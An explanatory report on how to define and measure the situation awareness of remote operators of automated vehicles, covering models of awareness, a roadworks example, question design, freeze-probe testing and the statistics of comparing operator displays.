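# Measuring the situation awareness of remote operators of automated vehicles

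## What remote operators do and what situation awareness means

Automated vehicles drive without a person at the wheel but cannot yet handle everything they meet on the road, so the companies that run them employ remote operators, who monitor, advise or drive the vehicles from distant control rooms through a communication link. How well an operator understands the traffic around a vehicle is a matter of situation awareness (SA), a concept from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers have long measured SA in pilots, hospital staff and drivers. Remote operators present a different problem because they know the scene only through cameras and data, and often start watching after a situation has begun.

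Suppose a driverless car reaches roadworks on a two-way street, where cones close its lane. A temporary traffic light shows red, but a worker in a high-visibility jacket is waving vehicles through by hand, a few at a time from each side. The car's software detects the worker and the cones but cannot classify the arm movements, so it stops the car and sends a request for help. In a control room several hundred kilometres away, an operator who has just finished with another vehicle receives the request and video of the street. The operator did not see the approach to the roadworks or the last group of cars going through, and must now decide whether the car may go while traffic builds up behind it.

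### Monitoring, assisting and driving

What the operator can do about it varies by service. Many writers split remote operation into remote monitoring (watching one or more vehicles that drive themselves, ready to respond), remote assistance (giving the vehicle information, permission or a path while its automation keeps driving) and remote driving (steering, braking and accelerating from a distance). *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistance from driving by dividing the vehicle's software into three stages. The Sense stage locates the vehicle, identifies the objects around it and predicts their movements. The Plan stage selects a manoeuvre, a path and a speed. The Act stage turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The operator is assisting if their input enters at Sense or Plan, and driving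 if it goes straight to Act. At the roadworks, telling the car that the worker is waving it through is Sense input and drawing a path around the cones is Plan input, so both are assistance.

Shi and colleagues count some work as assistance even when the operator uses a steering wheel and pedals. For example, an operator might use them to show whether they would drive around a dark patch on the road or straight over it. This is assistance if the software uses the input only as information about the patch, such as that it is a shadow rather than an obstacle.

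They do not treat monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because they argue that a person always monitors for something, and what that is depends on the job. Driving requires continuous watching. Assistance usually does not, but it can in a case like the roadworks. Suppose the operator tells the car that a strip behind the cones is drivable. The automation may then disregard an object it had detected there, and its collision avoidance is no longer reliable, so the operator has to keep watching while the car is outside the conditions it was designed for. A single request can therefore require SA first for one judgement and then for sustained attention, and a test that ends when the operator answers would miss the second part.

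German law makes a similar distinction. Its "technical supervisor" may approve a manoeuvre or suggest another one, but the vehicle must check the suggestion and can reject it. The supervisor has no general duty to watch continuously. Since December 2025, a separate ordinance, limited to five years, has also allowed remote driving. Studies define these terms differently, so anyone comparing them should check the definitions. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) uses "remote assistance" for breakdown calls and passenger service, and puts advice to the vehicle under "remote management".

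In the United States most of these jobs are assistance jobs. Early in 2026 Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about them: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven use remote operators, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and Tesla said its operators can drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour. Aurora's operators, who work in Texas and Pennsylvania, can only advise its driverless trucks, according to Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 operators were on duty worldwide on 17 February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars; half of its operators work in the Philippines. No company would disclose how often its operators step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote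 helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The field has kept growing since. In August Waymo was deploying to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and in the same month Guthrie's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* (2026) described another trucking company's plans for remote staff.

Waymo states that its operators do not continuously monitor any vehicle and only respond to requests, so the example of an operator who first sees the scene when the car is already at the roadworks is realistic. Operators can answer these requests wrongly. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a prompt to an operator in Michigan, asking whether this was a school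 bus with active signals. The operator answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles, all with drivers on board, also passed it. There was no crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident but does not explain the wrong answer. The lights may not have shown up on the operator's screen, or the operator may have misread them or been looking at an old image. These failures have different remedies, so a useful definition of SA must distinguish them.

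### Endsley's three levels

Most researchers start from the definition of situation awareness (SA) that the engineer Mica Endsley gave in papers of 1988 and 1995. She defined SA as perceiving the elements of a situation within a span of time and space, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state in the near future. Her model treats these as three levels, each of which builds on the one below.

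Level 1, perception, covers what is there and where. At the roadworks, that means the cones, the red light, the worker, the direction the worker's arm is moving and the queue on the far side. For ordinary driving, Mutzenich and colleagues also include road signs, the time of day and the weather at this level.

Level 2, comprehension, is understanding what these things mean together. The operator understands that the worker's signal overrides the red light, that it is meant for this car and not the van in the next lane, and that the gap between the cones and the kerb is wide enough to drive through. In this scheme, Level 2 also includes distances to nearby objects, which are hard to judge from video.

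Level 3 is projection. The operator predicts that the worker is about to stop traffic on this side and let the other side go, so a car that sets off five seconds from now will meet oncoming traffic in the single open lane.

An operator can do well at one level and fail at the next. Mutzenich and colleagues give the example of a crowd that blocks the road. A human driver might edge forward through it, but would know not to if the people had gathered around a casualty. An operator could locate every person in that crowd correctly but misread why they had gathered, and so give terrible advice. Succeeding at a higher level after failing at a lower one is much harder, because an operator who never saw the worker has no gesture to interpret. In Austin, an operator who missed the signal would have failed at Level 1. An operator who saw the lights but mistook them for something else would have failed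 at Level 2, and better cameras might not have helped.

### Rival accounts of the concept

Researchers disagree about whether SA is a state of knowledge in one person's head, and this affects what they should measure. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of reviews in the journal *Human Factors*, sets out the main alternatives to this view.

In the perceptual cycle model, which Smith and Hancock proposed in 1995, awareness is a loop in which people's expectations direct where they look, and what they find changes their expectations. An operator who opens a request labelled "construction zone" will look for cones and workers, and may overlook a cyclist coming up on the inside. If this is right, a set of answers from one moment captures only part of the process, and the researcher needs a record over time of where the operator looked, in what order,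 and what they expected to find. Eye tracking provides part of that record. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes another method, in which researchers record operators saying aloud what they are doing and thinking, then analyse the recording.

Other researchers see SA as a property of the whole system of people, tools and interfaces, rather than of any individual. In their view, it arises in the exchanges between these parts. In the Austin incident, the car had already stopped and its prompt named the right hazard, but the operator answered incorrectly, and the automation acted on that answer while the stop arms were still out. A test of the operator alone would not reveal whether the yes-or-no prompt contributed to the error, or why no later check caught it. To find out, a researcher would have to trace what information each part of the system held and passed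 on. Current practice falls short of this. One of the reviews that Moens and colleagues cover reports that researchers measured system SA with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a self-rating questionnaire, and with stand-ins such as eye tracking, both of which collect data from individuals.

Sarter and Woods wrote in 1995 that SA is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". If so, an SA score does not measure a single quantity, and it would be better to measure attention, memory and the other processes separately and report them under their own names.

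Moens and colleagues lean somewhat towards this position, treating SA as an umbrella concept whose content depends on the context of use and on whether the researcher is studying a person, a team or a system. This is workable for testing remote operators, provided researchers state which of these they measured. All fourteen reviews in the meta-review refer to Endsley's three levels, and most of the tools they cover are meant to measure all three levels or overall SA. Researchers who want results comparable with earlier work will therefore probably start with the three levels too, though this practical reason for using them isn't evidence that the mind works in three steps.

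### What distance takes away

Endsley's model developed around people who are physically inside the vehicle they control, such as pilots and drivers. Mutzenich and colleagues keep its three levels but argue that a remote operator reaches them under different conditions.

Remote operators lack some of the sensory information that a driver in the car has. They do not feel the car accelerate, brake or tilt, and without those cues people judge speed poorly. Sound is of lower quality, if it is transmitted at all, and competes with noise in the control room. Some operators have complained of driving "deaf". A forward camera shows less of the relative motion between near and far objects that helps people judge depth, and lower image quality removes other depth cues. It is therefore harder to judge on a screen than through a windscreen whether a gap beside traffic cones is wide enough for the car.

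The field of view also depends on the cameras and how the operator uses them. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned a robot's camera to the side to inspect something and forgot to turn it back. The operator thought the camera was facing straight ahead when it was pointing 90 degrees to the left, and drove the robot into the crowd. The operator may have perceived everything on the screen correctly but was wrong about how the camera's view lined up with the robot, which a driver sitting in a vehicle hardly ever has to think about.

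Images also arrive late. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found company averages from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about two metres in 150 milliseconds and three and a half in 250. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and T-Systems, a network company that Mutzenich and colleagues cite, sets the limit for useful interaction as low as 50. No one has established a threshold for remote assistance. An operator has more time to respond when the car is standing still, although the worker's arm and the oncoming traffic keep moving.

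At the roadworks, not having seen the approach may matter more to the remote operator than any of this. A driver builds up awareness on the way to a hazard with little effort, while the remote operator starts with none. In one study that Mutzenich and colleagues describe, people who watched traffic videos needed between 7 and 20 seconds to reproduce the layout of a three-lane road, and 20 seconds or more to judge the relative speeds of the cars. People who take over from a partly automated car while sitting in it are faster. They needed around 3 seconds in one on-road study and 5 to 8 seconds in another where they had been busy with a tablet, presumably because they had kept some sense of the road. Field trials with semi-autonomous vehicles on rough terrain are closer to the remote case. Operators there took about 29 seconds to gain SA when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, and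 162 seconds on average when it could not specify the problem.

Those trials used older off-road robots, so their numbers do not apply to robotaxis. The contrast between them is more useful, because a car that cannot classify a worker's gesture may also be unable to give its operator much information about the problem. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, which his office released with Interiano's, gives an average time from request to response of "a matter of seconds". Both findings can be true, because answering a narrow question about one object takes less awareness than rebuilding a whole scene. But a quick answer does not prove that the operator got beyond Level 1, and anyone measuring SA in this work has to decide how much of the scene the operator was supposed to understand.

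Remote operators can have information that a driver in the vehicle would lack. The vehicle's sensors detect things that human eyes cannot, other cars in the fleet may have reported the same roadworks an hour earlier, and some systems let the operator replay the minutes before the request. However, Mutzenich and colleagues warn that the extra data could overload the operators it is meant to help. A wrong answer on a situation awareness test has at least two possible causes. The operator may have overlooked something on the screen, or the screen may never have shown it. A researcher who records the street but not the displays cannot tell which.

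### Four kinds of measure

Moens and colleagues sort the many tools for measuring SA into four categories by combining two distinctions that earlier reviews had used separately. The first is between direct measures, which obtain data about SA itself, and indirect measures, which infer SA from a process that leads to it, such as visual attention, or from a result of it, such as reaction time. The second is between subjective measures, which rely on an evaluation by the operator or an observer, and objective measures, which use data that need no such evaluation.

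| | Subjective | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Self-ratings: operators score their own SA, for example with SART | Probes: questions about the situation with right or wrong answers, as in the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which halts the task to ask them |
| Indirect | Observer ratings: a trained person watches the operator work and gives a score | Physiological metrics: eye tracking, or electrical activity of the brain |

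In the roadworks example, an operator giving a self-rating would say afterwards how well they had understood the scene. A researcher using a probe would ask the operator which side the worker was about to release and check the answer against the recording. An observer would note whether the operator looked at the far queue before answering, and an eye tracker would log the same glance without anyone having to judge it.

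Some measures don't fit neatly into the grid. In their introduction, Moens and colleagues count observer ratings as direct assessments, although an observer can only infer what an operator knows from what the operator says and does. Reaction times and errors fit the definition of an indirect, objective measure, but they are not physiological. The four cells are therefore safer to use as a guide to what a score is based on than as a strict taxonomy.

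The same study is the broadest survey of the evidence on these tools. Moens and colleagues searched five databases, most recently in February 2025, and screened 2,254 articles for peer-reviewed systematic reviews of SA measurement. Fourteen qualified, all published between 2013 and 2024. Together they cover at least 477 separate primary studies. The true number is higher because two of the reviews did not list their studies clearly enough to count. About a tenth of the 477 appear in more than one review. The team extracted 38 tools from the reviews, along with whatever the reviews reported about validity, reliability and ease of use. Two authors independently scored the quality of each review on a standard checklist.

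A review of reviews is limited by what its sources report, and most of the fourteen gave no details of how researchers had administered the tools. None of them focused on remote vehicle operation. Five concern healthcare and two concern driving; construction, sport and cybersecurity have one each, and the other four span several fields. Researchers had used 26 of the 38 tools with healthcare professionals and only six with drivers. Of the tools whose setting was reported, 84 per cent had been used in simulations and 48 per cent in real work. Applying the findings to remote operators therefore means assuming that a tool that works for a nurse at a bedside or a driver in a simulator also works for someone who has just been connected to a vehicle on an unfamiliar street.

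## Working out what the operator needs to know and writing the questions

Before researchers can score an operator's answers as right or wrong, they have to decide which facts the operator ought to know. In the roadworks example, the colour of the worker's jacket is easy to ask about and check, but no decision depends on it. Researchers usually identify the facts that matter through a goal-directed task analysis. They interview people who know the job about its goals, and break each goal into smaller ones. They then list the decisions each smaller goal involves and the information each decision requires, and base the test questions on that information.

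Mutzenich's doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (2022), gives an example from ordinary driving in which the main goal might be to reach the destination safely and a smaller goal to avoid hazards on the way. At the roadworks, a smaller goal is to enter the single open lane only when it is free. To decide whether to let the car go now, the operator has to see what the worker's arm is doing and where the oncoming vehicles are (Level 1), understand whether the worker is waving at this car (Level 2), and predict whether the lane will stay free until the car has left it (Level 3).

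Mutzenich cites Endsley's meta-analysis of 243 papers, which found that some had skipped the task analysis or asked questions that had little to do with the job. Interviews are also limited, because remote operation is new and few people have done it for long. Other methods can fill some of the gaps. *Analyzing the remote operation task* uses core task analysis, which starts from the demands of the road environment and works out the skills and knowledge operators need to meet them. *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios* starts from the situations in which vehicles need help.

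### A different list for each kind of work

Mutzenich argues that remotely steering a barge and remotely driving a forklift differ so much that each would need its own analysis. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of monitoring, assisting and driving a car.

Someone monitoring several cars mainly decides which of them needs attention. At the roadworks, this person has to notice that the car has stopped and that it is not just waiting at a light, but does not yet need to know the width of the gap beside the cones. Someone assisting the car needs to know that width, what question the software has sent, what it has failed to recognise and how it will use the answer. A remote driver needs most of this too, plus the car's speed, the direction of its wheels and its distance from the cones, all of which change from second to second.

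Link quality matters for both assistance and driving. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem et al., 2026) describes a car that arrives at a construction site, calls an operator, passes through with the operator's help and then continues alone. If the connection degrades while the car is passing through, the operator can no longer control it properly, and the automation is outside the conditions it was designed for. Stopping may not be safe either. In earlier simulations, some of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line on an urban road could be unsafe when another vehicle was following. An operator guiding a car through a construction site should therefore know what is behind the car and what the car will do if the link fails.

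*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) shows one way to draw up separate lists. Five experts imagined supporting a fleet of self-driving vehicles by remote driving, and four by remote assistance. They mapped what the vehicle and the operator would each do, then rated 57 pieces of information for display on the operator's screen. Such a list is a good source of possible questions, but the experts rated only what the screen should show permanently. They left out brief warnings, such as low tyre pressure, which an operator may still need to notice and understand.

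How often operators perform a task is a poor guide to how many questions to write about it. Andersson and colleagues used a simulator to test an operator interface for transport between freight hubs. They describe supervision as always relevant, assistance as sometimes relevant, and remote driving as rarely relevant but presumably very critical when needed. They give roadworks as one example of when remote driving might be needed.

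The British standards body BSI covers all three kinds of work in one guide, *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (2025), also known as BSI Flex 1887. The guide deals with selecting, training and managing operators, assessing and maintaining their competence, and workstations. For now it applies only to development testing and advanced trials before early deployment. An SA test would fit under assessing competence, although the guide's scope statement does not mention any measure of SA. The statement does tie the guidance to the operating conditions a vehicle is designed for. The questions in an SA test should also fit those conditions, so a service that runs only on motorways needs few questions about pedestrians.

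### Subjects that only remote work makes necessary

A remote driver cannot feel the car move, so *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* recommends asking about speed, slope, transmission quality, wheel position and whether all the car's systems are working, as well as the positions of other objects. It also suggests studying how operators obtain this information, for example by tracking how often they look at the speed indicator.

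These suggestions are for remote driving, so a researcher testing assistance should not copy the whole list. Asking for the speed of a car that is stopped at the cones would be pointless. Link quality and the state of the car's systems still matter, because a frozen image or a blocked sensor could make the operator's advice wrong.

The same paper adds that operators must know the traffic rules of the country where the car is, which matters for companies that employ operators abroad, as Waymo does. This requirement also complicates scoring, because an operator who says the car must wait for the red light may have missed the worker or may not know that the worker's hand signal takes priority. Mutzenich, whose participants were ordinary drivers, removed questions that required precise knowledge of the rules. With professional operators, it makes more sense to test knowledge of the rules separately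 beforehand, so that a wrong answer about the scene is easier to interpret.

### What people report without set questions

A task analysis lists what operators should know, which is not necessarily what people take in from a video. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) studied what people take in by asking them to describe driving scenes in their own words. They reasoned that set questions limit what people can show. For example, someone may be aware of the weather throughout but get no credit because nobody asks about it.

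The researchers filmed a 32-minute drive in the south of England and cut it into eight silent videos, two each from motorways, A roads (main roads), rural roads and residential streets. Ten people with UK driving licences watched the videos online, imagining they were the driver. For half the videos they also had a rear view, which made no clear difference to what they said. When each video stopped, they answered two questions aloud: what is happening, and what will happen next? They heard sample answers first, because people in an earlier trial had not known what to say. The samples probably made the answers fuller, but may also have suggested what to mention.

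The answers came to more than 8,000 words. The researchers broke them into separate items, such as a vehicle's colour or location, and grouped similar items into themes. This produced a taxonomy with six themes for the present and four for the future.

| Question | Theme | Share of items | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | Road | 30% | Type of road, layout, signs |
| | Actions of the driver and other vehicles | 23% | Overtaking, waiting, pulling out |
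| | Driver's perspective | 21% | Position relative to other cars, speed |
| | Other vehicles | 21% | Type, location, purpose |
| | Pedestrians and other road users | 5% | Location, age, what they are carrying |
| | Hazards to anticipate | 1% | Keeping a distance |
| What will happen next? | Driver's own actions | 43% | Pulling back into lane |
| | Actions of other road users | 25% | A car behind trying to overtake |
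| | Impending hazards | 19% | A pedestrian stepping out |
| | Changes in the road | 13% | An approaching bend |

These shares should not determine how many questions a test has on each theme, because they depend on what the videos showed. Pedestrians account for only 5 per cent of the items in the first answers, but few videos showed any, and every participant mentioned them when they appeared. The drive did not pass any roadworks, so the study has no data on how people interpret a worker's gestures.

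Sorting the items took judgement. A second person coded a fifth of the transcripts and at first agreed poorly with the lead researcher. After the two settled on more detailed rules and coded everything again, their agreement rose to at least 80 per cent on every theme. Someone who used the taxonomy without that training might not reach the same level of agreement.

Participants often commented on how fast they were going. One said of a country road that they were going "a lot faster than 30 mile per hour". Mutzenich and colleagues count this and some other estimates as wrong because the researchers had driven at or below the speed limit throughout. But the paper gives no recorded speeds, and if the limit on that road was above 30, the participant may have been right. Scoring answers to a speed question requires logged speeds. Misjudging speed is still a real risk. Another participant judged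 that there was enough time to get through a green light, and a remote driver who made the same judgement with a poor sense of speed might accelerate into the junction.

The study also offers evidence against treating perception, comprehension and projection as separate steps. When asked what was happening, one participant described a bend and added that they would slow down because they could not see around it. Another worked out that the road had filter lanes for turning right and then noticed passing two of them, so understanding guided perception rather than the other way round. Mutzenich and colleagues conclude that people build comprehension and prediction together. To keep the two halves of the taxonomy separate, they had to move remarks about the future out of the answers about the present.

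Endsley treats the levels less rigidly than critics sometimes suggest. She has called their strict separation a "fallacy" and accepts that people go back to look for details that support what they have understood. The transcripts don't establish how the mind works, since people can mention the present and the future in one sentence however they arrived at each. The practical problem for question writers is that they have to label each question as Level 1, 2 or 3 when the answer may draw on all three.

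Free descriptions can't replace scored questions. One participant reported 90 per cent less than another, and nobody can tell how much of that difference came from lower awareness rather than a habit of saying little. Free descriptions do reveal things that set questions miss, though. Some participants predicted that nothing would happen, or pointed out that there were no pedestrians or bends ahead. Such answers can be correct and useful, but an operator gets no credit for them if the test asks only for hazards. Questions should therefore allow "none" as an answer.

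### Turning the taxonomy into scored questions

In her thesis, Mutzenich used the taxonomy to write 48 questions for 16 driving videos, with one question per level for each video. She kept the numbers equal because earlier tests had far more questions about perception, which are easier to write. Earlier researchers had disagreed about the levels. In one study, the distance to the next turn counted as Level 2, while in another, the time until the next turn counted as Level 3.

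Twelve people tried out the questions and typed their answers. Sixteen of the 48 questions were too easy, meaning that more than 83 per cent of people got them right, and three were too hard. Questions this easy or this hard are little use for comparing people or displays, because nearly everyone gets the same score. Some were easy because they asked about things that had been in view for the whole video, so Mutzenich changed them to ask about the last few seconds.

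Other questions were faulty in ways that are hard to spot without a trial:

- People could answer "Why might the sun present a hazard in the next few seconds?" without watching the video. The new version asked why they should leave a large space to the car in front. The intended answer was that glare would hide its brake lights, though "to have time to stop" seems just as reasonable.
- "Are you likely to accelerate in the next few seconds?" had no definite answer. It was also a yes-or-no question, which people get right half the time by guessing.
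- A question about what pedestrians were doing with their car had two true answers, because one was de-icing a window and the other was getting in. The new version specified which person it meant.
- Some people did not know the word "gantry", or what "trajectory" meant in a question about the road ahead.

One question asked what was unusual about a bus stop. The intended answer was that a car was parked in it, but some people answered that the stop was a wooden hut, which was also true and unusual. This question is still in the final set, although the thesis says that it was eventually replaced. It was moved from comprehension to perception, but the wording and the problem are the same.

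Mutzenich then ran an exploratory factor analysis on answers from 94 people (given as 96 in one passage), collected in an experiment on rear-view video and sound. This method identifies groups of questions that the same people tend to get right or wrong. If the three levels were separate abilities, the perception, comprehension and prediction questions should each have formed their own group.

Mutzenich grouped the questions into four factors: spatial and environmental awareness, anticipatory hazards, dynamic driving actions, and other road users. The first three factors each contain questions from all three levels of situation awareness, while the fourth has only comprehension and prediction questions.

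This is weak evidence for those four factors. Together the factors explain 36 per cent of the variance in the answers, and only 32 of the 48 questions are assigned to one. One statistical test suggested eight factors and another two or four, so the number was partly a matter of judgement. Recommended sample sizes for this kind of analysis range from 55 to more than 500, and the data scored "mediocre" on a standard check. The fourth factor is based on three questions, two of which concern the same abandoned council vehicle. People who worked out what that vehicle was for would tend to get both right, whatever their general awareness of other road users.

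The questions were fairly consistent with each other overall (Cronbach's alpha was 0.83, where the maximum is 1). This consistency does not show that the questions measure SA, or that people who score well would be good operators. The participants were members of the public watching recordings, and their answers did not affect any vehicle.

The case against reporting one score per level is stronger than the case for the four factors, because it doesn't depend on this analysis alone. According to Mutzenich, Endsley also advises scoring every question separately, because a combined score, or one score per level, is less sensitive to differences. The levels are still useful as a checklist when writing questions, since without them it is easy to write a test that covers almost nothing but perception.

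### Nine questions for the roadworks

*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* requires that a question be relevant to the operator's SA, that it be clear and not subjective, and that its answer be easy to mark as right or wrong. The questions below apply these requirements to an operator assisting the car. The researcher stops the video just as the worker is waving the car on, a few seconds before the worker turns to release the other side. The last column gives a faulty alternative to each question.

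| Level | Question | Ground truth | Faulty alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What was the worker's arm doing? | Waving traffic on (front camera) | "Was there a worker in the road?" Guessable, because the request mentions roadworks |
| 1 | What colour was the temporary light? | Red (front camera) | "What colour was the worker's jacket?" Irrelevant to the decision |
| 1 | What, if anything, was directly behind the car? | A delivery van (rear camera) | "How many vehicles were queuing behind?" Unanswerable, because the van hides the rest |
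| 2 | Which signal applied to the car? | The worker's (traffic rules for that street) | "Was the situation normal, cautionary or dangerous?" No agreed right answer |
| 2 | Which vehicle was the worker waving on? | This car (instructions given to the worker) | "Why was the worker waving?" Several true answers |
| 2 | How much room would the car have beside the cones: too little, under half a metre to spare, or more? | Measured gap minus the car's width | "How many centimetres wide was the gap?" Unanswerable from the video |
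| 3 | Which traffic will the worker release next? | The oncoming side (recording after the stop) | "Will the traffic move again?" Guessable, because it always will |
| 3 | What will the car meet in the open lane if it sets off in five seconds? | Oncoming vehicles (recording after the stop) | "Will it be safe to go in five seconds?" No agreed right answer, because people accept different risks |
| 3 | What will the car do if the link fails beside the cones? | The programmed response (vehicle documentation) | "How likely is the link to fail?" One event cannot prove an estimate right or wrong |

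Even the better versions need care. Asking which vehicle the worker was waving on reveals that the worker was waving someone on, so the operator has to answer the question about the arm first or in a different run. The question about what traffic the worker will release next has only two likely answers, so an operator who guesses will be right about half the time. Operators could also memorise the car's response to a failed link, and the question would then test their training rather than their grasp of the scene. Several of the answers are easy to establish only because the researcher has staged the roadworks; on a public road, somebody would have to work out afterwards what the worker meant.

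Two simple checks will catch many faulty questions before a full trial. First, people who have not seen the video answer the questions. If they do better than chance on a question, it can be guessed without watching. Second, a few experienced operators watch the whole recording as often as they like and answer separately. If they disagree on a question, it probably either has no agreed right answer or cannot be answered from the video.

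Whether to keep a question that everyone gets right depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher comparing two displays can drop it, because it will not show a difference between them. A company deciding whether someone is fit to start work should keep it if it tests a critical fact. For example, nearly every trained operator should notice that a traffic light is red, but the company needs to identify anyone who does not.

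## Stopping the task to ask questions

Researchers can test what an operator knows about a scene by pausing the simulation, blanking the operator's screens and asking questions, which they call freeze probes. In the roadworks example, the simulation would stop just as the worker waves the car on, and the operator would have a minute or two to answer questions such as which traffic the worker will release next. The standard version of this method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the late 1980s and which researchers at first used mainly with fighter pilots in simulators.

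### The procedure

Endsley published detailed instructions in the 1990s, and later guidance has tightened some of them. A test runs like this:

1. Train the operators. Explain how to answer each question, then run practice trials with frequent stops. Three to five stops are usually enough. Tell operators to do the job as they normally would and to treat the questions as secondary.
2. Pick the moments to stop at random. When stops coincide with particular events, participants work out the pattern and prepare. The usual rule is to have no stop in the first three minutes and at least two or three stops per run. Endsley originally allowed stops one minute apart, but current advice is three to six minutes.
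3. Halt the simulation and blank every display. If several operators are taking part together, stop them all at once and do not let them talk.
4. Draw questions at random from the full set, making sure that they cover perception, comprehension and projection. Current advice is to ask about 10 to 15 per stop.
5. Ask operators to answer every question, even those that seem irrelevant, and to guess if they are unsure.
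6. End the stop after a fixed time, two minutes at most, however many questions the operator has answered. Then resume the task where it left off.
7. Mark each answer right or wrong against the ground truth. The simulator's log supplies most of this. For some comprehension and projection questions, an expert with full knowledge of the scene has to decide. An unanswered question counts as wrong, and a question that was not drawn does not count at all.

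Drawing the questions at random helps keep them from directing the operator's attention. If they covered only the most important things in the scene, the operator would learn from them where to look when the task resumed. An operator may also think a question about the road behind the car is pointless because they have not noticed the van there. A researcher who needs certain questions at every stop can include them, but Endsley advises mixing in others drawn from the whole set. Otherwise operators shift their attention to whatever they expect to be asked about, and higher scores on those questions may hide a loss of awareness elsewhere.

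Numerical answers need a tolerance, which the researcher should set before the test. In Endsley's example, an estimate of ground speed is correct if it is within 10 miles per hour of the actual speed. That tolerance would be far too wide for a remote driver edging past cones at 5 miles per hour, who could answer "15" and be marked right.

Marking answers only as right or wrong can also hide a habit of reporting things that are not there. A version of the method for nuclear control rooms deals with this by asking whether a reading has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Its scoring separates changes the operator missed from reported changes that never happened. The same distinction would help with a question such as "What, if anything, was directly behind the car?", because on a busy street someone who always answers "a vehicle" will otherwise look well informed.

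### Why the answers should not be added up

Scoring questions separately, as Endsley advises, matters because a gain on some questions can cancel out a loss on others in a single total. In an example from *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026), thirty people worked with a four-legged robot in a mock search-and-rescue task. One group saw guidance through augmented reality glasses, which overlay graphics on the room, and the other saw the same information on a phone.

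The group with glasses did better on perception questions about the robot, but no better on questions about understanding or predicting what it was doing. On questions about their surroundings, they did no better at any level. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people used the time they no longer spent looking at a map to look at the graphics instead of the room. Someone who saw only a higher total score might have concluded that the glasses made people more aware of hazards.

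Some researchers combine the answers into one score. In the flight-simulator experiment *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants answered 38 questions at six stops fixed in advance, and their score was the number they got right. A participant who got better at reading instruments but worse at predicting the aircraft's path could therefore get the same score as before.

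Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, analysed answers both by level and by individual question. Participants played a video game in a simulated self-driving car, while some received vibrations that signalled road and traffic conditions. Those who felt the vibrations answered more questions correctly and looked up at the road less often. Pandey also varied when the questions appeared and treated this timing as a separate condition, to separate its effect from that of the vibrations.

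If a researcher analyses 15 questions separately with the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, and the tests are independent, there is a 54 per cent chance of finding at least one difference where none exists. The researcher can reduce this risk by naming the few questions that matter most before the test begins, or by using a stricter threshold. Combining the questions into one score for each level of situation awareness requires fewer tests, but opposite changes within a level can cancel out.

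### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose a company compares two displays using 24 operators, each of whom uses both. With each display, the researcher stops the task three times and asks 5 questions from a set of 15 at each stop. That gives 24 × 3 × 5 = 360 answers per display, or 24 per question. A fourth stop raises the number per question to 32.

| Design | Answers to each question, per display |
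|---|---|
| 24 operators use both displays, 3 stops, 5 questions per stop | 24 |
| 24 operators use both displays, 4 stops, 5 questions per stop | 32 |
| 24 operators use both displays, 3 stops, 10 questions per stop | 48 |
| 12 operators use each display, 4 stops, 5 questions per stop | 16 |

Endsley reported that asking each question 30 to 60 times per design option had been adequate in earlier tests where every participant used every option. The company therefore cannot reach this range by adding together the answers for both displays. With five questions at each stop, three stops are too few and four just reach the range.

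Reaching 30 does not guarantee a clear result, though. Suppose operators answer a question correctly 19 times out of 32 with the old display (about 60 per cent) and 24 times out of 32 with the new one (75 per cent). If all 64 answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from 7 percentage points in favour of the old display to 38 in favour of the new one. A difference at least this large would occur about 18 per cent of the time if the displays were equally good. The company would need about 150 independent answers per display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 60 and 75 per cent.

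The answers are not independent, however. With four stops, the 32 answers to a question come from only 24 people, so some people answered it twice. The problem grows when the researcher combines questions. If five of the 15 questions are about perception, three stops yield about 120 perception answers per display, five from each operator. Those five will tend to be mostly right or mostly wrong, depending on how observant the operator is.

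When each person gives several answers, a standard formula estimates how many independent answers they are equivalent to: n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r), where n is the total number of answers, m the number from each person and r the correlation between one person's answers. If r is 0.2, 120 answers, five from each person, are equivalent to only about 67 independent ones. A comparison between displays loses this much precision when different people use each display. If everyone uses both, the researcher can recover some of it by comparing each operator's answers across the two displays. Mixed-effects logistic regression can make this comparison and also account for some scenes being harder than others. A simple chi-square test cannot, because it assumes that each person gives only one answer.

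If the questions at each stop are drawn at random from the full set, one question may come up 16 times and another 32 times. The researcher can avoid this by never repeating a question for the same operator, so that each operator gets all 15 exactly once over three stops. However, an operator who remembers the earlier questions may guess which ones are left.

### Evidence that it works

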